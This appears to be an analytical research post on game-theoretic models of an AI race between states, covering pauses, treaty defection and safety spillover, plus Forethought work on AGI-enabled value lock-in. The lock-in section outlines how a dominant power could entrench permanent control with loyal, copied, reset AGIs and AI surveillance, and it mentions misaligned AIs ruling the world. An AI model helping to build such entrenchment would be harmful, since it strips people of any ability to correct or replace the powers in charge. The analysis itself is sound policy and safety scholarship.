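| 1 | 0.2 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |

A pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller or luck matters more. Roussel and colleagues represent luck with σ, which they describe as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. However, some state always wins in their model, no matter how high σ is, so the result does not show what states would do if they doubted that anyone could win. Mathematically, σ is the inverse of decisiveness in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model, so the effect of luck matches their finding that less decisive races are usually safer.

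Subversion requires a capability gap. Suppose W = 1, σ = 0.1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, which gives it an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and fears a catastrophe. The laggard races because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Both states race if C is below this range and pause if it is above.

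Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the temptation to race peaks when one state has a small lead, although they say it peaks when the states are neck and neck. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, preemption extends to C = 1.6 when the states are level and to C = 3.1 when the leader is ahead by about 0.13. At that lead, the weaker state has more to gain from racing than it would at parity, and the leader is not far enough ahead to pause while its rival races.

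They attribute the trust and subversion worlds partly to allowing C to exceed 1. But a very high C is equivalent to a very low enmity, which Armstrong and colleagues already allow, so other changes, such as the all-or-nothing choice between pausing and racing, must account for the new worlds.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would move states towards a pause. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit later that year. Both are evidence of growing concern, but they are little help in judging the size of C relative to W. Governments may have come to value winning more over the same period, whereas Roussel and colleagues assume that everything else stayed the same. They also concede that there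 currently seems to be little room for a moratorium.

### Why RAND expects acceleration

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) are less hopeful. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the American research organisation RAND, they conclude that incentives will favour acceleration until countries can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the risks.

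In their model, two countries choose between an ordinary pace of development and a faster one that neglects safety. The first country to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can replace human thinking in most important tasks, gets A, and the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country at the ordinary pace has only a chance x of beating an accelerating rival. If either country accelerates, both lose c, the cost of the added risk.

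Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this advantage is worth more than the added risk:

**(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c**

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is below the value of the advantage. Otherwise it is a stag hunt, a type of coordination game. For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the advantage is worth 2.4, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 2.4.

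This condition agrees with Papenhausen's, despite the papers' titles. If a lone accelerator always wins (x = 0), the advantage is half the gap between winning and losing, which is Papenhausen's W. The expected loss from the added risk is p(W + |D|), the chance of doom times the drop from a safe victory to doom. Substituting both into Abraham and colleagues' inequality gives p < W/(W + |D|), the same crossover as before. Abraham and colleagues do not estimate A, B, x or c, so their model alone cannot show that the present race is a prisoner's dilemma.

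Their pessimism comes partly from assuming that both countries lose c in full as soon as either accelerates, even if the careful country wins. Holding back against an accelerating rival therefore makes a country no safer, and mutual acceleration is stable however large c is. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, only the winner's precautions matter, so a paused state that still wins prevents the catastrophe. If C is large enough, that possibility justifies pausing even against a rival that races.

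Harmony becomes possible in the RAND model if the countries suffer c only when the winner has accelerated. The same numbers then give a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 3, a coordination game when it is between 3 and 12, and harmony when it is above 12.

The RAND model also assumes that one country will certainly develop AGI, so neither can choose a world without it. The cost c covers only the extra danger from going faster. If AGI has a 10% chance of causing doom at the ordinary pace and a 12% chance at the faster one, only the extra two percentage points count against accelerating. In Papenhausen's model, a state that breaks a mutual pause adds the whole 12%, because nobody would build the AI if the pause held. Someone who thinks AGI is inevitable will therefore see a weaker case for restraint than someone who thinks a pause could prevent it, even if they agree on how bad doom would be.

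### Could a secret defector break the treaty?

Hunter Ash, a commentator whom Papenhausen quotes, argues that nuclear deterrence is not a model for an AI treaty. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it. If a rival secretly builds an aligned AI, a country that has kept the treaty will have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50%. Leopold Aschenbrenner similarly argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement on superintelligence would be unstable, because the incentive to break out of it and gain a decisive advantage is too great.

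In Papenhausen's formula, the defector already has every advantage Ash describes, since a lone builder wins for certain and faces no retaliation. If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good and its probability is 20%, a secret defector gets 0.8W − 1.8W = −W, compared with 0 for keeping the treaty, so the danger from its own AI deters it. Ash's figure of 50% is correct only if doom is no worse than winning is good.

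For comparison, Papenhausen gives payoffs for a nuclear standoff in which both sides can retaliate. A side that strikes alone gets −2 because the other side retaliates, a side that only retaliates gets −5, and each gets −4 if both strike. Neither side wants to strike unless it expects the other to, so this game is also a stag hunt, but here the deterrent is the enemy's weapons.

Ash's objection is stronger as a point about trust. The worse defeat is, the more confident a state in a stag hunt must be that its rival will pause. In the same case, the risk of doom is 20% and doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state needs to be 44% sure that its rival will pause. If losing is three times as bad, it needs to be 62% sure, and if losing is as bad as doom, 80% sure. The fear of a secret victory doesn't change the type of game, but it means that a treaty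 needs better inspections. Papenhausen accepts that verification is the hard part and doesn't claim that a treaty is politically feasible.

A state could still have good reason to secretly break the treaty if it thought doom less likely than its rival did. A state that put the risk at 5% instead of 20% would expect to gain 0.95W − 0.45W = 0.5W by building alone. It would face a prisoner's dilemma while its partner faced a stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues list such differences in perception among the factors their model omits.

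A defector may also face less risk than a state in an open race, since a project with no competitor can take its time. If working alone cut the risk from 20% to 8%, the defector would gain 0.92W − 0.72W = 0.2W. Papenhausen assumes the same risk whether one side builds or both do, which may understate the gain from secret defection.

Detecting acceleration early would make restraint easier to sustain. In an extended version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose their pace in each round until AGI arrives. Each country keeps to the ordinary pace until the other accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. With the earlier numbers and c = 1, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Over many rounds, restraint is stable as long as the chance that AGI arrives in any one round is below about 42%, if both paces bring in the same income before then. Above that threshold,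 a defector is too likely to win before the other country can respond. The threat of retaliation also would not deter a country that expects to accelerate undetected.

In all these models, a state in a stag hunt also needs to know whether its rival is racing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, warns against inferring incentives from behaviour, since chess champions could play chess furiously at an event where all the prizes were for checkers. Companies and governments that race might likewise be making a mistake, or be stuck in the worse equilibrium of a stag hunt, so their racing does not show that they face a prisoner's dilemma.

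According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), so far only the US government appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, and it could goad China into one. If the game is a stag hunt, a US decision to race would give China a new reason to race.

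## A model in which each result leads to several possible worlds

The models above give a rival's safe victory a single value, whatever the rival then does with its AI. In the post that presents her three simple games, Grace also describes "the complicated race/anti-race", a model in which each result can lead to any of several possible worlds. She used it to find a case that sounds like a good reason to race, but in which a player should put everything into safety.

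### From an argument to a model

The model grew out of an argument that Grace has had with friends. She says that nobody has a reason to race if winning kills both sides. The friend replies that there is some chance of surviving, that the other side will build the AI anyway, and that the future will go a little better if the friend's own side controls it. Grace suggests working on safety instead, since that would help everyone. The friend doubts that the other side would use the research and thinks its values are probably worse. Grace answers that any humans with that much intelligence available have a similar chance of reaching utopia. The friend then turns to the risk of a foolish lock-in of values, and adds that even if both sides are equally foolish, the friend's side may have better half-considered values to lock in.

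Her model turns these disagreements into numbers that a user can change. The two players are Alice and Bob.

1. Each player divides its effort between safety and capabilities, which means making the AI more powerful.
2. One of them wins by building AGI first.
3. Alice's chance of winning is a logistic function of her investment in capabilities relative to Bob's. This is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.
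4. Each player's total safety is its own safety investment plus a fraction of the other's. That fraction is the safety spillover.
5. Each player has one distribution of worlds if its AI is aligned and another if it is misaligned. These distributions reflect, among other things, how prone the player is to foolish near-term lock-ins.
6. The winner and the state of alignment determine which distribution applies.
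7. Together, these give each player an expected utility.

Let w be Alice's chance of winning, and q₁ and q₂ the chances that Alice's and Bob's AIs are aligned. To Alice, the race is then worth

**w × [q₁ × (own aligned) + (1 − q₁) × (own misaligned)] + (1 − w) × [q₂ × (rival aligned) + (1 − q₂) × (rival misaligned)],**

where each phrase in round brackets stands for the average value of the worlds that follow from that result.

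The worlds therefore affect Alice's choice only through four averages, so two very different sets of worlds with the same averages lead to the same advice. Two of the averages fix the scale, which leaves two free value parameters, one more than in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. Describing the worlds is still useful, because people can discuss whether Bob has a 5% chance of a foolish lock-in more easily than whether his victory is worth 0.95 or 0.90.

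### Rebuilding the example

Grace chose an example in which almost every input seems to favour racing:

- A misaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of causing a mediocre lock-in.
- If Alice causes a mediocre lock-in, it is always a good one, worth 5% of utopia. If Bob causes one, there is a 5% chance that it is terrible instead, worth −5% of utopia.
- With an aligned AI, Alice always reaches utopia, but Bob has a 5% chance of ending up in a "mediocre bad" world.
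- Bob puts everything into capabilities.
- Alice has a 50% chance of winning if she does the same and no chance if she puts everything into safety.
- The safety spillover is 50%.

The following calculation is reconstructed from this description and needs four further assumptions. A misaligned AI leads to utopia in the remaining 86% of cases. Doom is worth 0. Bob's "mediocre bad" world is worth −0.05, the same as a terrible lock-in. The chance that an AI is aligned equals its builder's total safety, rising from 0 with no safety work to 1 with full safety.

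| Result | Possible worlds | Average value to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice wins, aligned | utopia 100% | 1 |
| Alice wins, misaligned | utopia 86%, mediocre lock-in 7%, doom 7% | 0.8635 |
| Bob wins, aligned | utopia 95%, terrible world 5% | 0.9475 |
| Bob wins, misaligned | utopia 86%, mediocre lock-in 6.65%, terrible lock-in 0.35%, doom 7% | 0.86315 |

If Alice puts everything into speed, nobody does any safety work, so the AI is misaligned whoever wins. Her expected utility is 0.5 × 0.8635 + 0.5 × 0.86315, or about 0.863. If she puts everything into safety, Bob certainly wins, but half of her work carries over to his AI, which is then aligned half the time. Her expected utility is 0.5 × 0.9475 + 0.5 × 0.86315, or about 0.905, so she should choose safety even though it means giving up any chance of winning.

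| World | Value | Probability if Alice chooses all speed | Probability if Alice chooses all safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utopia | 1 | 86.0% | 90.5% |
| Mediocre lock-in | 0.05 | 6.8% | 3.3% |
| Terrible world or lock-in | −0.05 | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| Doom | 0 | 7.0% | 3.5% |

If Alice puts all her effort into safety, she halves the chance of doom. She also makes a terrible world about 15 times as likely, because Bob always wins and his aligned AI is sometimes wasted. Under these values, the trade is worth making. Grace likewise explains that getting the other side halfway to full safety is worth far more than the lost chance of winning, especially since Alice could win only by neglecting safety.

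The forum curator Lizka, who featured Grace's post on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2022, called the example "really useful" and the spreadsheet behind it "great", but did not discuss the numbers.

### The rule for all speed against all safety

A simple rule explains the result. The rule compares how much each of Alice's two strategies improves on the case where Bob is certain to win with a misaligned AI.

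- All safety leaves Bob the winner but gives his AI a chance of alignment equal to the spillover. It adds spillover × (rival aligned − rival misaligned).
- All speed leaves every AI misaligned but sometimes makes Alice the winner. It adds win chance × (own misaligned − rival misaligned).

All safety is therefore better if

**spillover × (rival aligned − rival misaligned) > win chance × (own misaligned − rival misaligned).**

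In the example, the left side is 0.5 × 0.08435, or about 0.042, and the right side is 0.5 × 0.00035, or about 0.0002. The right side is tiny because it hardly matters to Alice who builds a misaligned AI. Bob is worse only because he has a 5% chance of turning a mediocre lock-in, which is 7% likely, into a terrible one.

The rule does not include the value of Alice winning with an aligned AI. If she chooses all speed, her AI is never aligned, and if she chooses all safety, she never wins. Someone who argues that Alice should race because the future would be wonderful in her hands is relying on a result that neither strategy can produce.

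The spillover and the win chance are equal here, so they cancel, along with the value of Bob's misaligned victory. The rule then compares only the value of an aligned victory by Bob (0.9475) with that of a misaligned victory by Alice (0.8635).

The gap between an aligned victory by Alice and one by Bob can also be expressed as enmity. If a misaligned victory by Alice is the disaster, with value 0, and her aligned victory is worth 1, then Bob's aligned victory is worth about 0.62, so Alice's enmity is about 0.38. If doom is the disaster instead, her enmity is only 0.05. The same feelings about Bob can therefore look strong or weak, depending on how bad the disaster is.

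### What would reverse the result

The next table changes one input at a time and shows how far it has to move before all speed beats all safety.

| Input | Value in the example | All speed is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a terrible world | −0.05 | below −1.73 |
| Chance that Bob turns a good result into a terrible one | 5% | above 13% |
| Chance of doom, and of a mediocre lock-in, from misaligned AI | 7% each | below 2.7% each |
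| Chance that an AI is aligned without any safety work | 0% | above 62% |
| Safety spillover | 50% | below 0.2% |
| Alice's chance of winning at full speed | 50% | never |
| Value of a mediocre lock-in | 0.05 | never, up to the value of utopia |

The value of a terrible world has to change enormously, to less than −1.73. Alice would then need more than a 63% chance of utopia to accept the remaining risk of a terrible world over certain doom. The chance that Bob ends up in a terrible world only has to rise from 5% to 13%, and someone who considers Bob a fool or a tyrant could easily put it above 13%.

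The value of a mediocre lock-in does not affect the choice between the two extremes. Even if such a lock-in were as good as utopia, a misaligned victory by Alice would be worth 0.93, still less than an aligned victory by Bob. Alice would also do better by letting Bob win with her help (0.905) than by racing at full speed, even if she were certain to win that way (0.8635).

The fourth row concerns the reconstruction's assumption that an AI with no safety work behind it is certain to be misaligned. In the alternative, such an AI has a chance b of being aligned, and safety work removes a fraction of the remaining risk equal to total safety. If b is 50%, all speed is worth 0.919 and all safety 0.926. If b is 80%, all speed is worth 0.952 and all safety 0.939. Two people who agree about the value of every world can therefore disagree about racing because one of them expects alignment to be easy.

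The spillover threshold depends on how one reads the example. Grace mentions Bob's errors when his AI is aligned and when there is a mediocre lock-in, but she does not say whether he also errs in the 86% of cases in which a misaligned AI turns out well. It would be odd if he did not, since he would then be more likely to reach a terrible world through an aligned AI than through a misaligned one.

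If he errs in 5% of those cases too, the value of his misaligned victory falls from 0.863 to 0.818. All speed is now worth 0.841 and all safety 0.883. The difference is still 0.042, because the value of Bob's misaligned victory cancels out at equal spillover and win chance. But the smallest spillover at which all safety is better rises from 0.2% to about 18%. At a spillover of 10%, Alice should prefer all safety on the first reading and all speed on the second.

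### Dividing the effort

Alice can also split her effort between racing and safety, and the best split depends on how quickly her chance of winning falls as she moves effort to safety. Grace describes this relationship as a logistic curve but does not give its formula.

The simplest substitute is a straight line, on which Alice's chance of winning falls from 50% to 0% in proportion to the share s that she puts into safety. Her expected utility is then

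**0.8633 + 0.0892s − 0.0472s².**

This is highest at s = 0.95. The curve is almost flat near the top, with values of 0.904 at 75% safety, 0.9055 at 95% and 0.9053 at 100%. Grace's advice to go as slowly as possible is therefore not exactly right on a straight line, but Alice loses only 0.0002 by following it.

A logistic curve supports her advice more fully. Emery-Xu and colleagues use one with decisiveness m. Applied to the two players' capabilities investments, it gives Alice a 1/(1 + exp(m·s)) chance of winning if she moves a share s of her effort to safety and Bob does no safety work. At m = 5, full safety leaves her with a 0.7% chance, close to the 0% in the example. Full safety is her best choice at every level of decisiveness. Moving the first part of her effort removes most of her chance of winning, so moving the last part reduces it only slightly.

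If Alice's chance of winning depends instead on the ratio of the investments, it can equal her share of the two players' total capabilities work. That curve is also logistic (in the logarithm of the ratio), and it falls from 50% to exactly 0%. With this curve, even a little capabilities work gives her a useful chance of winning. Her best division is about 82% safety, which is worth 0.910.

On all three curves, Alice should put most of her effort into safety, though this conclusion is less secure when spillover is lower. The table uses the straight line and the first reading of Bob's errors.

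| Spillover | All speed | All safety | Best share of effort for safety | Value at the best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.863 | 0.863 | 50% | 0.880 |
| 10% | 0.863 | 0.872 | 56% | 0.884 |
| 25% | 0.863 | 0.884 | 68% | 0.890 |
| 50% | 0.863 | 0.905 | 95% | 0.905 |
| 75% | 0.863 | 0.926 | 100% | 0.926 |
| 100% | 0.863 | 0.948 | 100% | 0.948 |

Even with no spillover, Alice should put half of her effort into safety, because she wants her own AI to be aligned if she wins. Any work she does for Bob's benefit is in addition to that half. Above a spillover of about 54%, she does best to give up on winning.

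The thresholds for reversal compare only all speed with all safety. When a terrible world is worth −1.73, the two are equally good, but on the straight line an even split is better than either. All speed becomes the best division only when a terrible world is worth less than about −6.7, or about −3.3 if Bob also errs in the 86%. Even when all speed beats all safety, therefore, Alice may still do better by putting some of her effort into safety.

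On the logistic curve with no spillover, Alice should put about 25% of her effort into safety at m = 5 and only about 13% at m = 10, so a more decisive race again means less safety. At m = 5, her best share rises gradually to about a third as the spillover increases, then jumps to 100% at a spillover of about 11%. She does best below this point by competing seriously while taking some precautions, and above it by working only on safety, for Bob's use. An intermediate share is worse than either because it loses most of her chance of winning without giving Bob the full benefit of her work.

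At the jump, the two strategies have equal value, so choosing one over the other makes no difference. But two advisers who estimate the spillover at 5% and 20% would recommend nearly opposite policies, even if they agreed on everything else.

### The friend's darker case

The friend in Grace's dialogue imagines a much more dangerous race than the one in her example. In it, racing very likely ends in death, and any survivors very likely waste most of the future's value. The friend argues that it is still worth racing to determine who wastes it, because so much is at stake in the remaining cases.

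The same formula can represent this case. Suppose a misaligned AI always causes doom, an aligned victory by Alice is worth 0.1, and an aligned victory by Bob is worth half as much, 0.05. The spillover is again 50%, and Alice's chance of winning follows the straight line. If she puts all her effort into speed, everyone dies. She does best by putting about 83% of it into safety. If Bob's aligned victory is worth nothing to her, the best share for safety is 50%.

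The friend is right that who wins can matter a great deal even when most of the future's value is lost. In this case, though, it matters only if the winner's AI is aligned, and Alice cannot get an aligned AI by racing at full speed. Halving the value of every good outcome would not change her choice either, because doom is worth 0 and the only feature of the values that matters is the ratio of the value of Bob's victory to the value of hers.

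The friend's argument would be stronger if an unsafe AI had a fair chance of being aligned anyway, or if Bob ignored Alice's research. Bob does no safety work of his own, so without her research his AI always causes doom. In that case, Alice should split her effort evenly whatever Bob's victory is worth.

### Choosing a speed

In Grace's second model, players choose how fast to go instead of dividing their effort between safety and capabilities. The amount of alignment work each side does is set outside the model. This fits a situation in which different people do the two kinds of work, so slowing the capabilities researchers does not produce more safety researchers.

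Alice can no longer help Bob by moving effort to safety, which was her main reason for restraint in the first example. Whether she should still slow down depends on how speed affects the chance of alignment, which the post does not specify.

If speed has no effect on the chance that an AI is aligned, it affects only who wins. Alice should go as fast as possible if her own victory is worth more to her than Bob's, and as slowly as possible if it is worth less. With the values from the example, Alice prefers to win if both AIs have the same chance of being aligned, so she should speed up. If her AI has a 20% chance and Bob's has a 50% chance, her victory is worth 0.891 to her and his is worth 0.905, so she should let him win.

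A slower race may also give the fixed staff of safety researchers more time. Elsewhere in the post, Grace argues that even one extra year could be valuable, since safety research and policy work continue every year. Suppose that at a moderate pace Alice has a 50% chance of winning and either side's AI has a 60% chance of being aligned. By hurrying, Alice could raise her chance of winning to 70%, but the race would end sooner, leaving both sides less time for alignment. With the values from the example, hurrying is worthwhile only if the chance of alignment stays above about 55%, so a fall of about five percentage points would cancel the 20-point gain in her chance of winning.

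In the example, these 20 points are worth little because Bob's victory is nearly as good as Alice's. If Bob's victory with an aligned AI led to utopia only half the time and to a terrible world the other half, Alice could accept a much larger fall in the chance of alignment.

### How much the example proves

Grace claims only that it is far from obvious whether a player in such a race should speed up or slow down, and she says the models "probably aren't very good". One counterexample gives considerable support to this claim, because someone who thinks a reckless rival always justifies racing has to explain why the reasoning fails in her example. The example doesn't show how often slowing down is the right choice, since she made up the inputs and picked them to surprise the reader.

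The model is also less favourable to racing than it first appears. Alice loses her whole chance of winning if she chooses safety, but she would not have gained much from winning. If the AI is aligned, a win by Bob is worse than a win by Alice by only 5% of the value of a utopia, and if it is misaligned, the winner hardly matters. People who want to race usually think much more depends on who wins.

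It is also unusual to call an AI "misaligned" when it leads to utopia 86% of the time. Grace made AI "pretty safe" on purpose, to show that caution can be the best policy even if most careless projects turn out well. If a misaligned AI always caused doom, all speed would be worth 0 in the reconstruction and all safety about 0.47, so a more dangerous AI strengthens her conclusion. But her assumption that AI is fairly safe makes the results hard to compare with those of models that treat misalignment as a disaster.

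The model may assume too much spillover for a rival like Bob. He spends nothing on safety, yet half of Alice's safety work makes his AI safer. Some work might carry over this way, such as a training method that is both safer and cheaper. Other work would require Bob to run tests, delay a release or give up some performance, and a rival that puts everything into capabilities would presumably refuse. The friend in the dialogue raises this doubt. It matters more on the reading in which Bob also errs in the 86%, because all speed is then better than all safety if the spillover is below 18%.

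Bob's behaviour is fixed too. He races whatever Alice does, even if he would be better off doing something else. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, both sides choose what to do, but they have no safety work to share.

Letting Bob choose makes the race much safer if he sees it as Alice does, with the roles reversed. With the straight line again, and safety capped at fully safe, Bob's best reply when Alice puts everything into safety is to put half of his effort there. Together with the spillover from Alice, this guarantees that his AI is aligned, and he still has a 75% chance of winning. There is also an equilibrium in which each player puts two thirds of its effort into safety. Half of each player's safety work spills over to the other and supplies the missing third, so both AIs are certain to be aligned, and each player's expected utility is 0.974.

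If Bob races as fast as he can, he must therefore have different values or beliefs from Alice, or be making a mistake. In her Trojan horse essay, Grace compares such mistakes to cities dragging wooden horses through their gates because other cities are doing the same, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers.

If an opponent is mistaken and will race anyway, Grace does not think doing nothing in the hope of a cautious equilibrium necessarily makes sense. She recommends combining restraint with communication, which might correct the mistake. Alice would gain a lot if the communication worked. Her expected utility would rise from 0.905, when she alone works on safety, to 0.974, when both players put two thirds of their effort into safety.

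## Near-term lock-in: what mediocre and terrible worlds are worth

Grace valued a mediocre lock-in at 5% of utopia and a terrible one at −5%. Whether such numbers are reasonable depends on how the winner of a race could permanently fix the world's values, and on how good or bad the resulting worlds might be.

### How a winner could fix its values in place

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that lock-in is possible in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They define it as a change after which some important feature of the long-run future, which could have turned out in many ways, has only a few outcomes with a real chance. This definition covers both human extinction and a wise society that settles on its values after centuries of thought. Near-term lock-in is the narrower case in which poorly considered values are locked in soon after the AI is built.

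The philosopher William MacAskill describes how it might work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose that one country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. It could take these steps:

1. Build an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give that AGI the power to enforce it, for instance by making all police and military AIs obey the constitution.
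3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. Restart the original AGI from time to time to check that the working AGIs still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the interpretation to the Supreme Court.

All four steps require aligned AIs, so this kind of lock-in belongs on the aligned branch of the outcome tree. If alignment fails, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AIs to end up ruling the world.

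Extinction is as permanent for humanity as lock-in, but another civilisation could still take humanity's place. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos at about 50%. If these successors were as good as humans on average, preventing extinction would be worth perhaps 75% less than it first seems. A locked-in regime leaves no room for successors, because it keeps its territory and can stop rivals from arising.

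Another difference is that slow drift needs no decision, whereas near-term lock-in depends on what the people in power choose to do. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, lists "gradual disempowerment" as one route to a bad permanent state. In that scenario, people irreversibly lose influence over their own societies as AI improves step by step. This could happen no matter who built the first AGI.

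Those people's control could become permanent even if they only meant to keep order during a few turbulent years. A government that can secure its position for 10 years might use the time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

### Could it really last?

A lasting institution would have to preserve its values, keep acting on them and fend off challengers. Finnveden and colleagues discuss these tasks in turn.

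Writing preserves only a small part of what its writers thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of a new technology. An institution with AGI could store whole minds and consult them about cases that their makers never imagined. Digital copies also resist decay, because the chance that random damage alters a majority of them falls exponentially with the number of copies.

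Acting on the values is harder, because an AGI has to keep learning about the world, and what it learns might change its goals. The institution could reset its AIs often, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, or present a hard case to many fresh copies in different ways and compare their answers. If some argument kept changing the AIs' minds, the institution could keep them from hearing it. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technology altogether.

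Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. Its AIs could do every essential job, so it would survive a strike or a mutiny by humans. It could also assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses, or more, cost about $10 an hour, and Finnveden and colleagues expect the price to fall. Natural disasters would rarely threaten the institution, since it could store everything it needed to recover in many places. They allow that alien civilisations could challenge it, though it might not meet any for billions of years.

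Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about preservation and challengers solid, but are less sure that AIs would keep acting on the same values. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They say much less about whether anyone would create such a society than about whether it is feasible.

One objection is that no regime has lasted nearly that long. Finnveden and colleagues reply that past regimes fell to invasion, the death of leaders, new technology and rebellion, and that a dominant institution run by AGIs could avoid all four. The evidence on how much leaders' deaths matter is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would have ruled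 only four years longer without ageing. If Sandberg is right, immortal rulers would add little stability by themselves, and the argument depends mostly on replacing soldiers and officials with loyal AIs.

MacAskill thinks that people who can use new technology to edit their own beliefs may make some of them unshakeable, and that rulers who can use it to design new beings may design loyal ones. A reader of Forethought's *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* raised another objection, that both abilities lead to instability. The effect depends heavily on whether one group is already dominant, because a single ruler could use these abilities to enforce agreement, while competing groups could use them to grow apart.

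Finnveden and colleagues accept that different institutions might also end up with similar values if they all kept thinking. In that case, only institutions that refused to do some kinds of philosophy could lock in a wide variety of values. But such a refusal is typical of a near-term lock-in, in which the ruler stops reflecting too early.

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), he named lock-in as a weak point of that argument and called his main discussion of it hand-wavy. *AGI and Lock-in* fills in much of the missing detail about whether lock-in is feasible, but a race model also needs the probability of lock-in, and there is little evidence about that. MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future (a measure of how widely the possibilities are spread) will fall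 by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. This is his personal judgement, and it covers good lock-ins as well as bad ones.

### Good, mediocre and terrible lock-ins

Some lock-ins would be welcome. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good to enshrine basic human rights, or to set up an institution so that only democratic votes and moral reflection could change it. Some permanence may even be needed to prevent a worse lock-in later.

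In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) value futures on a scale where extinction is 0, assuming no morally valuable successor replaces humanity, and a "best feasible future" is 1. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future worth more than 0.9 is a "eutopia", and one worth more than 0.5 is "mostly great". The classes of locked-in world can be valued on the same scale.

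| Locked-in world | Value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Good | above 0.5 | lasting protection for rights, votes and further reflection |
| Mediocre | from 0 to a small fraction of 1 | comfortable lives, but most of what could have been valuable never comes about |
| Terrible | below 0 | a dictator tortures enemies for entertainment |

Worlds between a small fraction and 0.5 have no name here, but a race model can give them any value it likes.

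The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted existential risks differently in 2013. His four categories are extinction, permanent stagnation (humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity), flawed realisation (it reaches maturity, but in a dismal way that it cannot put right) and subsequent ruination (it makes a good start and later loses everything). A regime that halts technology to protect its values would be permanent stagnation, while one that spreads through space with foolish values would be a flawed realisation. Bostrom's categories describe how humanity loses its potential, so a flawed realisation may be worth slightly more than nothing or far less. A race model has to separate these two outcomes, because a party might accept a risk of doom to avoid a world worth far less than nothing, but not to avoid one worth slightly more.

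People living in a locked-in world may misjudge which class it belongs to. MacAskill points out that a future dictator could design a population that sincerely endorses the regime. A commenter on *Here Are The Pathways* imagines a world where humans and their descendants live well but permanently torture other sentient beings for convenience, like factory farming on a larger scale. Someone who counted only human lives would call that world comfortable, even though it could be considered terrible if every sentient being counted.

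### How far a comfortable world falls short of the best

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which about a hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it. These people are very happy and almost completely free, war has ended, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. Most people would probably be delighted with this future. Is its value close to 1?

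On Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, a common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.5 only if an even chance of the best feasible future or extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people would find that gamble reckless. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view is not intuitively obvious, but they conclude that most plausible moral views put most worlds far below the best.

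One of their reasons is that a single flaw can spoil an otherwise excellent world. Future people might mistreat digital minds, misunderstand what makes a life go well, or divide the resources of space badly, and never notice the mistake. To illustrate, Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48, and only about 1.5% of futures are worth at least half that much.

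Two futures whose five factors both average 0.78 can have different products. If every factor is 0.78, the product is 0.29. If four factors are 0.95 and one is 0.10, the product is 0.08. A lock-in that gets almost everything right and one important thing wrong could therefore be mediocre.

The result depends on multiplying the factors. If value were their average, the two futures would be equally good. The factors may also not be independent, since a society that is wise about one question is more likely to be wise about others. Moorhouse and MacAskill present this only as a toy model.

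Their other main reason is scale. Suppose value is proportional to the resources a civilisation uses well. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. A common-sense utopia around one star would be worth almost nothing in comparison.

Someone could avoid this conclusion by setting an upper limit on how good things can get, since a common-sense utopia might then already be close to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that a limit on the value of the whole universe hardly helps. The universe is so large that humanity can change its total value only slightly, and within that small range, value still rises almost in proportion to resources.

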